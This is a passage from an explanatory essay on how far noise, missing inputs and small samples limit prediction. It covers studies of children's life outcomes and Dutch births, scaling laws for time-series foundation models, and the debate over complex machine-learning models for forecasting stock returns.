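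Freiesleben and Zezulka report in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026) that 160 teams submitted models. Scores were low for all six outcomes, though slightly higher for grades and material hardship. The best R² for grades was 0.19 (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, 2023), which means the typical error was only about 10% smaller than from guessing the average.

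The winning models also only modestly outperformed a linear regression on four variables chosen by an expert (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, 2026). The ranking of the models was partly luck. When the organisers redrew the test families at random, a different model came top for grades more than half the time.

### Hundreds of outcomes at once

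Six outcomes might happen to be unusually hard to predict, so in October 2026 Cantrell and colleagues, including Salganik, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 from more than 15,000 features recorded by age 9. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They chose the best model using one set of families and scored it on another, so that choosing among thousands of models would not inflate the result.

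The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The researchers also compared each chosen model with a regression on the single most informative feature, and the median gain in R² was 0.01. These are some of the most predictable outcomes:

| Outcome at age 15 | R², chosen model | R², one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Main carer is married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
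| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Main carer has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Most of these, including height, change slowly or were already partly settled at age 9. The chosen model predicted height much better than a simple regression whose one feature was the child's sex, but adding height at age 9 brought the regression up to 0.62 as well.

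Scales that combine several questions, such as a measure of material hardship, were easier to predict than other outcomes. Their median R² was 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the others. Chance variation in individual answers partly cancels out in a scale, so the highest R² a model could reach is higher.

This is a weak test of scaling, despite the large number of models. Cantrell and colleagues used methods from standard software libraries, and the full run took 959 hours of computing. They also used only half of the sample, 2,121 families, and kept the other half for a later check.

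The small sample clearly made some predictions worse. For 31% of outcomes, the one-feature regression beat the chosen model, even though the regression had been among the candidates. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of picking the best model with so little data. A better choice would have removed that part of the error without any new inputs.

A small sample can also hide weak signals. In the solvable models, each quantity that a predictor had to estimate added an error of about σ²/n. By the same rule, an ordinary regression on 50 features, trained on about 1,700 families, has an estimation error of about 3% of the variance. If the 50 features together explained 3% of the variance in the outcome, the regression would score near zero and appear to have learned nothing. Stock returns can also be partly learnable even when a model scores near zero.

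### Births in the Netherlands

A Dutch competition had far more data. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers used information up to the end of 2020 to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some entries used a survey about health, values, relationships, and whether and when people hoped to have children. Its training set had known outcomes for 987 people. Other entries used government registers, with about 4 million people in the training set. The registers record incomes, jobs, education, homes and family ties, but not what people want.

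The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) with recall (the share of actual parents the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect predictor scores 1. The results included:

| Predictor | Data | F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on basic demographic facts | Registers | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Best model | Registers | 0.59 | 0.35 |
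| Regression on stated plans for children | Survey | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Best model | Survey | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Both winning models combined many simple decision trees, a well-established method. The register model correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of those it predicted would have one did not.

The two datasets are not directly comparable because 22% of the survey's test group had a child, compared with 15% of the register group. Sivak and colleagues therefore retrained the best survey model with more complete records and tested it on the same people as the best register model. The survey model had a mean squared error of 0.09 and the register model 0.12, even though the register model was trained on more than 2,000 times as many people. Much of the survey's advantage came from the questions about plans. Without them, the best survey model's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

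More data of the same kind helped the register model. Its F1 was 0.50 when it was trained on about as many people as the survey model and 0.59 when it was trained on the full 4 million, though the score rose little after the first 100,000.

Bigger models did not help. One team pre-trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on about 19 million life histories written as sequences of events. Its F1 was 0.57. Another team adapted a language model with 8 billion parameters to read short biographies that Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had generated from the registers in *The Book of Life approach*. This model also scored 0.57, but the biographies the team gave it included a decision-tree model's prediction, to which the team attributed most of the score.

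Neither entry shows what a much larger effort would achieve. The transformer had 8 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the adapted language model. The biographies were only about three pages long, and access to graphics chips inside the secure computing system was limited. The test of sample size used only the winning method, with about 100 variables the team had picked by hand. A method that could use more of each record might keep improving up to a larger sample size.

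A further experiment hints that predictions still improved when the training data grew beyond 500,000 people. The researchers gave a survey model the register model's predictions as an extra input. When the register model used only the kinds of information that the survey also had, its predictions did not help after it was trained on 500,000 people, but they raised the survey model's F1 from 0.63 to 0.65 after it was trained on about 4 million. Adding the remaining register variables raised F1 to 0.68. The test group had only 395 people, so the gain from 0.63 to 0.65 could easily be chance.

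### Models trained on life histories

The Dutch transformer's approach was similar to that of life2vec, which Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained on Danish registers covering about six million people. Life2vec treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it predicted who would die with about 78% accuracy, better than simpler methods. That figure means little without the death rate in the test group. If half the group died, 78% would be well above the 50% expected from guessing, but if only 2% died, predicting that everyone would survive would be right 98% of the time.

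A transformer that starts from nothing needs a great many life histories, and most surveys follow only tens of thousands of people. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, started instead from a language model with 24 billion parameters that had already learned from ordinary text. They then trained it on the lives of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given part of a person's history, the model had to predict the next recorded event and the age at which it would happen:

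| Model | Correct event | Correct event and age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Decision trees | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Transformer without pre-training | 50.4% | 8.8% |

The language model more than doubled the decision trees' accuracy when predictions also had to get the age right, so the decision trees had left a lot of excess loss. Training on ordinary text seems to have made up for some of the missing life histories. For example, a model trained on text about apprenticeships does not need data on thousands of German careers to learn that apprenticeships often end in a vocational certificate.

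But the next recorded event is often much easier to predict than a teenager's grades six years ahead. In the German data, for example, the start of military service is almost always followed by its end. The advantage in predicting which event came next was also only 3.4 percentage points, so most of the improvement was in predicting when it would happen.

Swedish registers allow a rough comparison of the gains from better inputs and from bigger models. In *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility*, Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues (2025) turned the records of about 7 million people into short texts and predicted who would move to another municipality. Their main score averages precision over every possible cut-off, and random guessing would get 0.136. One small network scored 0.348 when given only a person's starting profile and 0.429 when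 also given yearly changes in work, family and income. On the fuller texts, a pre-trained language model with 600 million parameters scored 0.467 and a logistic regression scored 0.409.

Adding the extra inputs raised the score by 0.081, and switching from the small network to the language model raised it by 0.038. In early tests, performance stopped improving before the training set reached 500,000 examples. But the researchers did not tune the models' settings, and they updated only about a quarter of the language model's parameters.

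### What the interviews found

A low score could come from a high noise floor or from a predictor that has not learned enough. Lundberg and colleagues investigated the causes in the Fragile Families data. They divide prediction error into irreducible error, which corresponds to the noise floor, and learning error, which corresponds to the excess loss.

Any predictor must give the same forecast to all children with identical values on every feature, and the best forecast is their average outcome. Irreducible error comes from how much the children's outcomes differ from that average, and learning error comes from how far the forecast is from it.

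The researchers interviewed 40 families, deliberately including many whose child's grades were far from the best model's prediction. The main interviewer did not know the grades or the prediction. Three of the children, with changed names, were:

| Child | Predicted grade average | Actual | What the family described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He attended online school from the basement that term and often played video games |
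| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt gave the family crucial help |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought, and her mother sometimes threw her out |

No survey at age 9 could have recorded Charles's move to the basement, because he had not moved yet. The survey could have included a question about Lola's wider network, but did not. It included a question about how close Hennessey felt to her mother, but the lowest answer was "not very close", which also covered many much milder cases. All three problems raise the noise floor for the survey's inputs, and better questions could have helped with only the second and third.

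These explanations came after the fact, and almost any family could probably find a reason for a good or bad term. They show how the floor can be high but don't measure it. An event after age 9 adds to the floor only to the extent that the earlier information does not predict it. A parent's death from a long illness, for instance, might be partly predictable from health records.

In the interviews, different things mattered in different families, such as a mentor from another state or a landlord who built a gym in the basement. The interviews therefore did not point to a few extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. A survey that recorded all of these things would reduce the lowest achievable error, but it would make learning harder. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a model with even 1,000 features and an interaction for every pair would have 500,500 quantities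 to estimate, and the Challenge teams had 2,121 families to learn from.

### What a low score can show

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any outcome unpredictable on evidence like this. They argue that "irreducible" always means irreducible with particular information, and that nobody can know that only chance remains because nobody can list everything future researchers might measure. Their example is data on epigenetics, the chemical marks on DNA that affect how genes work, which researchers have only recently been able to collect on a large scale.

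The objection counts against the claim that lives are inherently unpredictable. It is weaker against the argument from noise, which requires only that the lowest achievable error is high with the inputs developers have. If nobody will record the missing facts for decades, a predictor can still learn everything useful from the available facts and stop improving.

The Challenge does not establish even that narrower claim. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a low score can be treated as a property of the outcome only if the models are varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible one. Missing or badly measured information must also be ruled out as the explanation. The 160 teams covered the methods available at the time, but their data had about six times as many features as training families.

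The sample-size formula for polygenic scores shows how much this matters. It gives the expected R² when many independent features each have a small effect. Two very different situations would both produce the Challenge's best score for grades:

| Highest possible R² | Independent features | R² with 2,121 families | R² with 100,000 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,700 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 22 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

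In the first case, most of the gap between the score and its ceiling comes from the small sample, and a larger study would more than double the score. In the second, adding more families would barely raise it. The figures are only illustrative, because real features overlap and interact, but a researcher could not tell from the score alone which case applied.

Results also vary widely for other people and outcomes. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of Americans in their 40s that reached an R² of 0.53 for log hourly wages. Predictions from the Fragile Families data may score lower than predictions for the whole population would, because adolescence is an unsettled period and the survey deliberately included many families with insecure lives.

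### Chance, missing inputs and small samples

For births, biology gives some independent information about the ceiling on predictive accuracy. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, having a partner, wanting a child and chance affected births. Two couples with the same plans could have different outcomes because one conceived sooner or lost a pregnancy. The simulation also included births after contraceptive failure.

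For the survey, the best possible F1 was 0.94 if 1% of births followed contraceptive failure, and 0.86 if 17% did. The best actual model scored 0.76. Chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception would account for between a quarter and three fifths of the gap between that model and a perfect score. This is a rough estimate, because F1 does not split neatly into unavoidable and avoidable error as squared error does.

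The true ceiling is probably lower than the simulation's, because the simulation assumes that everyone who had a partner and wanted a child within three years started trying at once, and that nobody changed their mind or separated. A few of its other assumptions have the opposite effect. For example, it treats some differences in fertility as random that might be predictable from genetic or medical data.

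In simulation, the highest possible score for the registers was 0.88 to 0.96, while the best actual score was 0.59. Most of this gap need not be learning error, because the simulation assumes that the predictor has data on whether people want a child, which the registers do not record. The four best register models used quite different methods but all scored between 0.57 and 0.59, and combining models did not help. The five best all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. The evidence suggests that predictions are fairly close to the best possible from these inputs, though larger models might still extract more from the detailed records. Asking people about their plans would probably improve predictions more than adding another 4 million records.

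The Fragile Families sample is too small to support a similar judgement about its outcomes. Learning error is probably substantial, since complex models often predicted less accurately than a single feature. But the Dutch register model still left 65% of the variance unexplained after training on 4 million people, even though it predicted only three years ahead. A much larger Fragile Families study would probably improve many of the scores but leave most of the variation in outcomes such as grades unexplained, because so much can happen to a child between 9 and 15.

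## Forecasting sales, traffic and electricity demand

Studies of life outcomes often cover few people and take years to produce each result. Businesses, by contrast, record sales, road traffic and electricity use every day or even every few minutes. These records, called time series, are noisy but plentiful, so researchers can use them to test more directly whether scaling laws hold when outcomes are partly random.

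### From simple methods to machine learning

For decades, elaborate methods struggled to beat simple ones. Spyros Makridakis has organised a series of forecasting contests called the M competitions. In the third, M3, published in 2000, entrants predicted 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics. Theta, which amounts to a weighted average of past values plus a trend, was one of the most accurate methods and beat the only neural network entered. As late as 2015, Green and Armstrong concluded that "complexity harms accuracy" whatever the method (quoted in Alroomi, Karamatzanis and Nikolopoulos, 2022).

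The 2018 M4 forecasting competition used 100,000 time series. All six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than an average of three simple methods, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). The winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent values count most. Its error was about 9% lower than that of the three-method average.

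Machine learning won the M5 forecasting competition outright in 2020. Entrants forecast Walmart sales across 42,840 series, 30,490 of which each tracked one product in one store, the most detailed level (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*). The winning entry averaged many decision-tree models, and its error was about 22% lower than that of the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing.

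The winners' main change was to train each model on many series at once. Most older methods fitted every series separately, and a hundred noisy values are too few to estimate many parameters reliably. The Walmart records covered only five Thanksgivings, so the holiday's effect on sales is hard to estimate from one product's history but much easier to estimate from thousands. M5 entrants also received prices and a calendar of events, which M4 entrants did not have, so some of the larger margin probably came from better inputs.

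### Why totals are easier to predict

The 22% is an average over levels of detail. The winner's error was only about 3% lower than the benchmark's for single products in single stores, but more than 50% lower for total sales across all the stores.

Adding up sales lowers the noise floor relative to the amount sold. Suppose a shop sells an average of 4 units of a product a day, and customers decide independently whether to buy one. Daily sales then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is 2, so even someone who knows the mean exactly will have a typical error of 50%. In general, the lowest typical error is 1/√mean:

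| Forecast | Mean sales | Lowest typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One product, one day | 4 | 50% |
| 100 such products, one day | 400 | 5% |
| 100 such products, 30 days | 12,000 | 0.9% |

These figures are minimums, because real sales usually vary more, for instance when some customers buy several units. Adding up sales across products cancels only independent noise. If unforeseeable events such as snowstorms typically move all sales up or down together by 3%, the error for the total can't fall below 3%, however many products it includes.

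For the same reason, a fact that barely improves the forecast for one product can greatly improve the forecast for the total. Suppose a holiday raises mean sales of each product from 4 units to 4.4. Knowing about the holiday cuts the typical error for a single product from 2.14 units to 2.10, or by 2%. For the total of 100 products, it cuts the error from 45 units to 21, or by 54%. The M5 results have much the same pattern. A small gain on single products is therefore consistent with their forecast errors being near their floor, and it can still be valuable to a company that plans deliveries for a whole region.

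### How a time-series foundation model works

The M5 winners pooled related series from one company. Developers of time-series foundation models pool series from many unrelated sources, and then use the trained model on series it has never seen. A typical design works as follows:

1. The developers rescale each series, so that a website with millions of visits and a shop with four sales a day look alike to the network.
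2. They cut the series into short patches, often of 32 readings, which play the same role as tokens in a language model.
3. A transformer learns to predict later patches from earlier ones. It usually predicts several quantiles, such as the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below.
4. To forecast a new series, the user supplies its recent history and the model continues it, without any retraining.

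The training loss for the 90% quantile penalises a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The best forecast is then the value that the outcome exceeds one time in ten. This loss, averaged over many quantiles, approximates the CRPS used for weather forecasts.

### Scaling laws with and without a floor

Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models*, trained transformers with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters on 8 billion readings. The data included traffic, weather, sound recordings and simulated electricity use in buildings. The researchers measured the error in predicting the next reading, and squared error fell as a power law with these exponents:

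| Resource | Exponent | Fall in squared error per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.042 | 9% |
| Training data | 0.062 | 13% |
| Compute | 0.031 | 7% |

A clear scaling law appeared only when the data stayed diverse. The researchers found none when they shrank the training set in ways that changed its mix of sources.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, used a similar range of model sizes and about 17 billion readings. They tested the models on held-out data from the training sources and on unfamiliar datasets. By their fit, doubling the training data lowers the average percentage error by about 10% on unfamiliar datasets but only 3% on the training sources. This is probably because more varied training data is more likely to include something that resembles a new series. Under log loss, however, extra data helped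 more on the training sources.

The models also needed at least 3 million parameters to beat exponential smoothing on unfamiliar data. On data for daily births in the United States, models with up to a million parameters missed the regular cycle, while those with 10 million or more reproduced it.

Neither team included a constant for the noise floor in its formula. The simpler formula may have fitted partly because both teams had removed noisy data. Edwards and colleagues dropped especially noisy datasets to keep training stable. Yao and colleagues kept only series whose estimated signal was at least 100 times as strong as the noise. But they counted slow movements as signal and fast ones as noise, so a series could pass the test and still be hard to predict.

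Shi, Ma and colleagues did include a floor in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024). They trained separate models on individual datasets, such as road traffic and readings from electricity transformers, and forecast 192 steps ahead. They compared power laws with and without a constant for the floor, using a score that penalises extra constants. The version with the constant scored better in 11 of 12 combinations of model type and dataset. This is good evidence that more data of the same kind would not reduce the error below some level, but not that this level is the true noise floor.

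Their theory also explains how much of the past a model should see. Like other extra inputs, a longer history lowers the floor but gives the model more to learn. With plenty of data, the theory's error from noise is proportional to

model size × complexity of the history / number of training examples

This resembles the formula for K separate coins, with more quantities to estimate as the model or the history grows. The best length of history should therefore increase with the amount of training data, and it did in the experiments. It also varied greatly between datasets. For hourly readings from electricity transformers, a linear model did best with more than 300 past values, even when it trained on only 11% of the data. For daily exchange rates, fewer than 30 worked best, even with all the training data.

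### How much larger models gain

By late 2025, there were signs that bigger models no longer forecast better. Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) introduced *Moirai 2.0*, a Salesforce model that was more accurate than a predecessor thirty times its size, and found that accuracy levelled off as they added parameters.

A plateau of this kind can come from a badly chosen learning rate. The best rate can change tenfold as a network gets wider, and Edwards and colleagues found that a poor choice can make a large model worse than a small one. A plateau can also occur without noise. *Scaling Law for Large-Scale Pre-Training Using Chaotic Time Series* (2025) tested models on artificial series that follow exact equations. Forecasting further ahead took exponentially more training examples, but the researchers found no comparable benefit from adding parameters.

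Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026), in *Toto 2.0*, dealt with the tuning problem directly. Their team at the software company Datadog searched for good settings on a model with 10 million parameters, then used a method that lets much larger models share those settings. They trained five models on up to 5 trillion readings. One test was the benchmark from *GIFT-Eval* (2024), which has 97 forecasting tasks in areas such as energy, retail and weather. The average ranks of four of the models, where lower is better, were:

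| Parameters | Average rank |
|---|---|
| 22 million | 26.8 |
| 313 million | 21.4 |
| 1 billion | 21.1 |
| 2.5 billion | 20.3 |

Each model beat the next smaller one, although the smallest two were also trained on less data. Better design helped even more than size. The new 22-million-parameter model ranked well ahead of the previous version of Toto, which had 151 million parameters and an average rank of 35.1.

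Ranks do not show how much the error itself falls. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, measured that on 23 tasks with 21 published models. Their baseline repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as last Monday's sales for this Monday. For forecasts 96 steps ahead, their fitted formula gives these errors as a share of the baseline's:

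| Parameters | 1,024 past readings | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 313 million | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

With 2,048 past readings, the smallest model's error is 28% below the baseline's, and a model more than 600 times as large has an error 34% below it. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the error by only about 3%, and a longer history stops helping at around 4,000 to 5,000 readings. The formula describes averages, and its predictions for particular combinations of model, history and forecast length were off by about 10%.

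Evidence from artificial series suggests that the models still have something to learn, although gains this small could mean that they are near the noise floor. Dai and colleagues generated series for which they knew the best possible forecast. The models had to infer from past readings which of two opposite rules a series followed. A predictor given the form of both rules could tell them apart almost perfectly from 512 readings. TimesFM 2.5, Google's foundation model, still had a gap to the best possible forecast that was 18% to 25% as large as the gap for a method that repeats the last value. The predictor had an advantage because it was given the form of the rules, but the noise floor cannot explain TimesFM's remaining error.

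Training TimesFM further on data from each real task cut its average error by about 15%, with the greatest improvement when the model was given only the latest 96 readings. Under the fitted formula, even a thousandfold increase in model size would lower the error by less than this further training did, so training on the series of interest can be a much more efficient way to improve forecasts than building a larger model.

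### Checking for leaked test data

A model might also score well because its training data included the test series. The GIFT-Eval researchers compared models trained with and without such leaks and found that leaked data usually raised scores, especially for longer forecasts. They therefore supply about 230 billion readings for training, separate from the 177 million for testing, according to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). But developers can train on other data, and a fixed test set may end up in later models' training data. *TS-Arena* (2025) avoids this by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist.

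Comparing results before and after a model's training cut-off can also reveal a leak, if the later period is not harder to predict. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) checked this with two time-series foundation models whose documented training data ruled out leaks in both periods. Their errors changed by less than 2% between the periods.

Leaked test data is unlikely to explain why the larger Toto models did better. The models trained only on Datadog's own computer-monitoring records and artificial series. The team chose settings using GIFT-Eval's validation data, but used the same settings for all five models. The three largest models also took the top three places on TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks from datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Size mattered less there, since the 313-million-parameter model slightly outranked the one with a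 billion.

Dai and colleagues also refitted the formula without data from any of the Toto models. With 2,048 past readings, it predicted the five Toto models' errors, averaged over forecast lengths, to within about 1%. The small gain from size therefore holds even for models not trained on public data.

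## Predicting stock returns

Traders act on forecasts of stock prices, and their trades move those prices. By contrast, a forecast of tomorrow's traffic or electricity use usually has little effect on the outcome.

Suppose a share sells for $100, and a pattern in past data implies that it will be worth $103 on average in a month. If investors normally expect such a share to return 1% a month, those who know the pattern will keep buying until the price reaches about $102, which brings the expected return back to 1%. The $103 estimate was right, but the pattern no longer predicts an unusual return. Prices in prediction markets adjust in the same way.

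The noise floor for returns therefore depends on both the forecaster's inputs and what other traders know. When many traders adopt a better model, returns become harder to predict from the information that model uses. A pattern can survive if it is too small to cover trading costs, if profiting from it means taking risks that few people want, or if nobody has found it. Tests on past data miss the effect of traders adopting a new model, because their trades could not have changed past prices.

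### Typical accuracy

Researchers usually predict the excess return, which is the return on shares minus the interest rate on a safe investment. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested the standard predictors and found that the historical average return almost always gave better forecasts. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, asked whether economic theory could improve the results. They forecast monthly returns on the S&P 500 index up to 2005 from valuation ratios, such as company earnings divided by share prices. Their R² compares each forecast with the historical average known at the time:

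| Link between valuations and returns | Monthly R² |
|---|---|
| Estimated from past data | −0.66% to 0.32% |
| Estimated, with implausible signs ruled out | −0.45% to 0.43% |
| Fixed by theory | 0.24% to 0.97% |

Using theory to set the link between each ratio and returns, rather than estimating it from a few decades of volatile returns, improved the monthly forecasts from every ratio tested. Part of the original error was therefore excess loss. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) reports that the best machine-learning models now reach a monthly R² of about 1% to 2%.

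### What a small R² is worth

An R² below 1% would be almost worthless for predicting one child's height, but it can be valuable to an investor. The relevant comparison is with the Sharpe ratio, the mean excess return divided by its standard deviation. For US shares since 1871, Campbell and Thompson put the monthly Sharpe ratio at 0.108, which gives a square, S², of about 1.2%. The value of a forecast follows in four steps:

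1. An investor who weighs average return against variance buys shares in proportion to their expected excess return divided by its variance.
2. Without a forecast, the holding stays constant and the average excess return on the portfolio is proportional to S².
3. With a forecast, the investor holds more when expected returns are high, and the average becomes proportional to (S² + R²)/(1 − R²).
4. When both quantities are small, the forecast therefore raises the average by a proportion of about R²/S².

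One forecast had an R² of 0.43%, which implies an increase of about 36% (0.43/1.2) in an investor's average return. For a fairly cautious investor, that is about 1.7 percentage points a year.

Part of the increase comes from taking more risk. With risk unchanged, the same formulas give a gain of about 17%. When Campbell and Thompson also limited how much the investor could borrow, the forecasts were commonly worth half a percentage point of return a year, before trading costs.

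The same arithmetic makes a high R² suspicious. At a monthly R² of 10%, the investor's average excess return would be more than ten times what it would be without a forecast. Campbell and Thompson call such regressions "too profitable to believe", because anyone who had one could quickly become rich.

Small advantages are worth more to a trader who can make many separate bets. Suppose each bet wins or loses $1, and the trader picks the right side 51% of the time. The R² of these predictions is only 0.04%, but the expected profit grows faster than the standard deviation:

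| Independent bets | Expected profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.02 | $1 |
| 100 | $2 | $10 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $100 |

After 10,000 bets, the chance of an overall loss is only about 2%. But a cost of two cents per bet would wipe out the expected profit. For the risk to be this low, the bets must also be nearly independent, but shares tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of bets had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the total profit from 10,000 bets would be about $1,000 instead of $100.

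### The virtue of complexity

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) argues for using large models to forecast stock returns. It proves that, under its theoretical assumptions and with a suitable penalty on large weights, expected performance keeps improving as the number of parameters grows beyond the number of observations. Forecasters have traditionally kept their models small, because a few hundred months of noisy returns are too little data to estimate many parameters reliably.

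They tested this on monthly returns of the whole US market from 1926 to 2020. The inputs were 15 standard predictors, including interest rates, inflation, valuation ratios and the previous month's return. The method, known as random Fourier features, works as follows:

1. Multiply each predictor by a random number and add up the results.
2. Take the sine and the cosine of the sum, which gives two new features.
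3. Repeat with new random numbers to produce up to 12,000 features.
4. Fit a regression on these features to the last 12 months of returns, with a ridge penalty on the weights.
5. Invest in the market in proportion to the forecast for the next month, then move forward a month and start again.

With enough features, such a model can approximate almost any smooth relationship between the predictors and returns. When 12,000 weights are fitted to 12 returns, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the method picks the set with the smallest weights. Kelly (2025) explains in *The Virtue of Complexity* that adding features gives the method more perfect fits to choose from, so it can find one with smaller weights and less erratic forecasts. With little or no penalty on large weights, performance is worst when the number of features is close to the number of months.

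The table compares the largest model with an ordinary linear regression on the 15 predictors, both with the same strong penalty. The information ratio is like a Sharpe ratio, but leaves out returns from holding the market.

| Training window | Model | Monthly R² | Annual Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Linear | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12 months | 12,000 features | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
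| 60 months | Linear | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 60 months | 12,000 features | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 120 months | Linear | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 120 months | 12,000 features | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The linear models show that a forecast can be profitable even when its R² is negative. If the best possible forecasts had an R² of 0.5%, forecasts three times as large would have an R² of −1.5%. A trader could still profit from them by making smaller bets.

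Kelly and colleagues emphasise that the large model's information ratio with a 12-month training window is statistically significant, and that the strategy cut its investment before 14 of 15 recessions. But the small linear model earned about as much for its risk with the same window, so much of the benefit came from the penalty. The large model also did no better with ten years of training data than with one, although it should have improved if it was learning a stable relationship.

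Kelly also works for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm. The reported gains come from simulations on past prices, not from profits the firm has earned.

### Nagel's critique

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that the large model's forecast is a weighted average of the returns in its 12 months of data, as it is for any regression with more features than observations. Each month's weight depends on how closely that month's predictors resemble their current values.

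Most of the predictors change slowly, so the past month most similar to the current one is nearly always the latest. The model therefore gives the most weight to recent returns and buys after the market has risen, a strategy called momentum. When the predictors fluctuate more, every past month is less similar to the current one and the model takes smaller positions.

Nagel built a rule that does the same thing without any fitting. It gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the recent variance of the predictors. He compared it with the 12,000-feature model without an explicit ridge penalty:

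| Strategy | Information ratio | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 features | 0.255 | 2.4 |
| Simple momentum rule | 0.388 | 3.7 |
| 12,000 features, after allowing for the simple rule | 0.100 | 0.9 |

The t-statistic is the estimated gain divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want a value of at least 2. The simple rule accounts for about two thirds of the complex model's gain, and the rest could easily be chance. If the true information ratio were 0.1, reaching a t-statistic of 2 would take about 400 years of returns.

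Nagel tested whether the complex model had learned from the data that momentum was profitable. He altered the past returns so that falls tended to follow rises. The model kept following a momentum strategy and lost money after adjusting for the market's return. In another test, he removed most of the predictive information from the 15 predictors but kept their slow movements and changes in volatility. The strategy performed almost as well as before.

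### Other critics and the replies

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. Kelly and colleagues had left out the intercept, the constant term that lets a regression predict the average return. When Guo and colleagues included it, the heavily penalised model's forecasts closely followed the historical average, and neither that model nor the unpenalised one beat that average. A historical average over a 12-month window is a kind of momentum rule, so this finding fits well with Nagel's.

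Their analysis also shows that error can fall as a model grows even when the predictors contain no information about returns. In that case, the best forecast is the average return. A larger unpenalised model has smaller weights, so its forecasts move closer to that average and its error falls towards the noise floor. A falling error curve is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the model also beats a simple baseline.

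Another objection concerns how the researchers measured the gains, which was to average the performance of 1,000 models with different random features. According to Nagel, Daniel Buncic found that performance no longer rises with model size if the 1,000 forecasts are combined before being scored. Kelly and Malamud replied that combining many small models in effect produces a complex model. Hasan Fallahgoul calculated that samples as small as theirs contain too little information to learn a complex relationship. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) notes that, in practice, the benefits of adding features vanish beyond about 50 features per month of training data.

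Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, such as its number of features, from its effective complexity. A strong penalty can make a model with thousands of features behave like a much simpler one.

Nagel's test with altered returns is strong evidence that the complex model did not learn its momentum strategy from the data. The market-timing results therefore do not show that a larger model learned more from 12 monthly returns. The test does not refute the mathematical result that, with the right penalty, extra parameters need not make predictions worse and can help when the true relationship is complicated and the data are informative enough.

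The gains have also faded. Nagel found that almost all of them came before the 1970s, and Guo and colleagues found that the model's success collapsed after 1975. Traders may have removed the pattern, but it may also have been partly luck. Predictors can also weaken when companies change their behaviour. For example, companies now pay shareholders more through share buybacks, so dividends have become a poorer guide to stock returns.

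### Models that learn from many companies

A model that predicts individual shares has more data to learn from, because each month provides thousands of returns instead of one. Nagel's objection is weaker here, since the model can compare similar companies as well as nearby months.

*Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Bryzgalova's (2026) conference discussion of a paper by Chen and colleagues, reports that Gu, Kelly and Xiu found in 2020 that neural networks and combinations of decision trees predicted returns better than penalised linear models. Their networks had roughly 30,000 parameters, far fewer than language models have. Bryzgalova also cites a 2023 study in which deep learning's advantage shrank after researchers subtracted trading costs and excluded the smallest companies.

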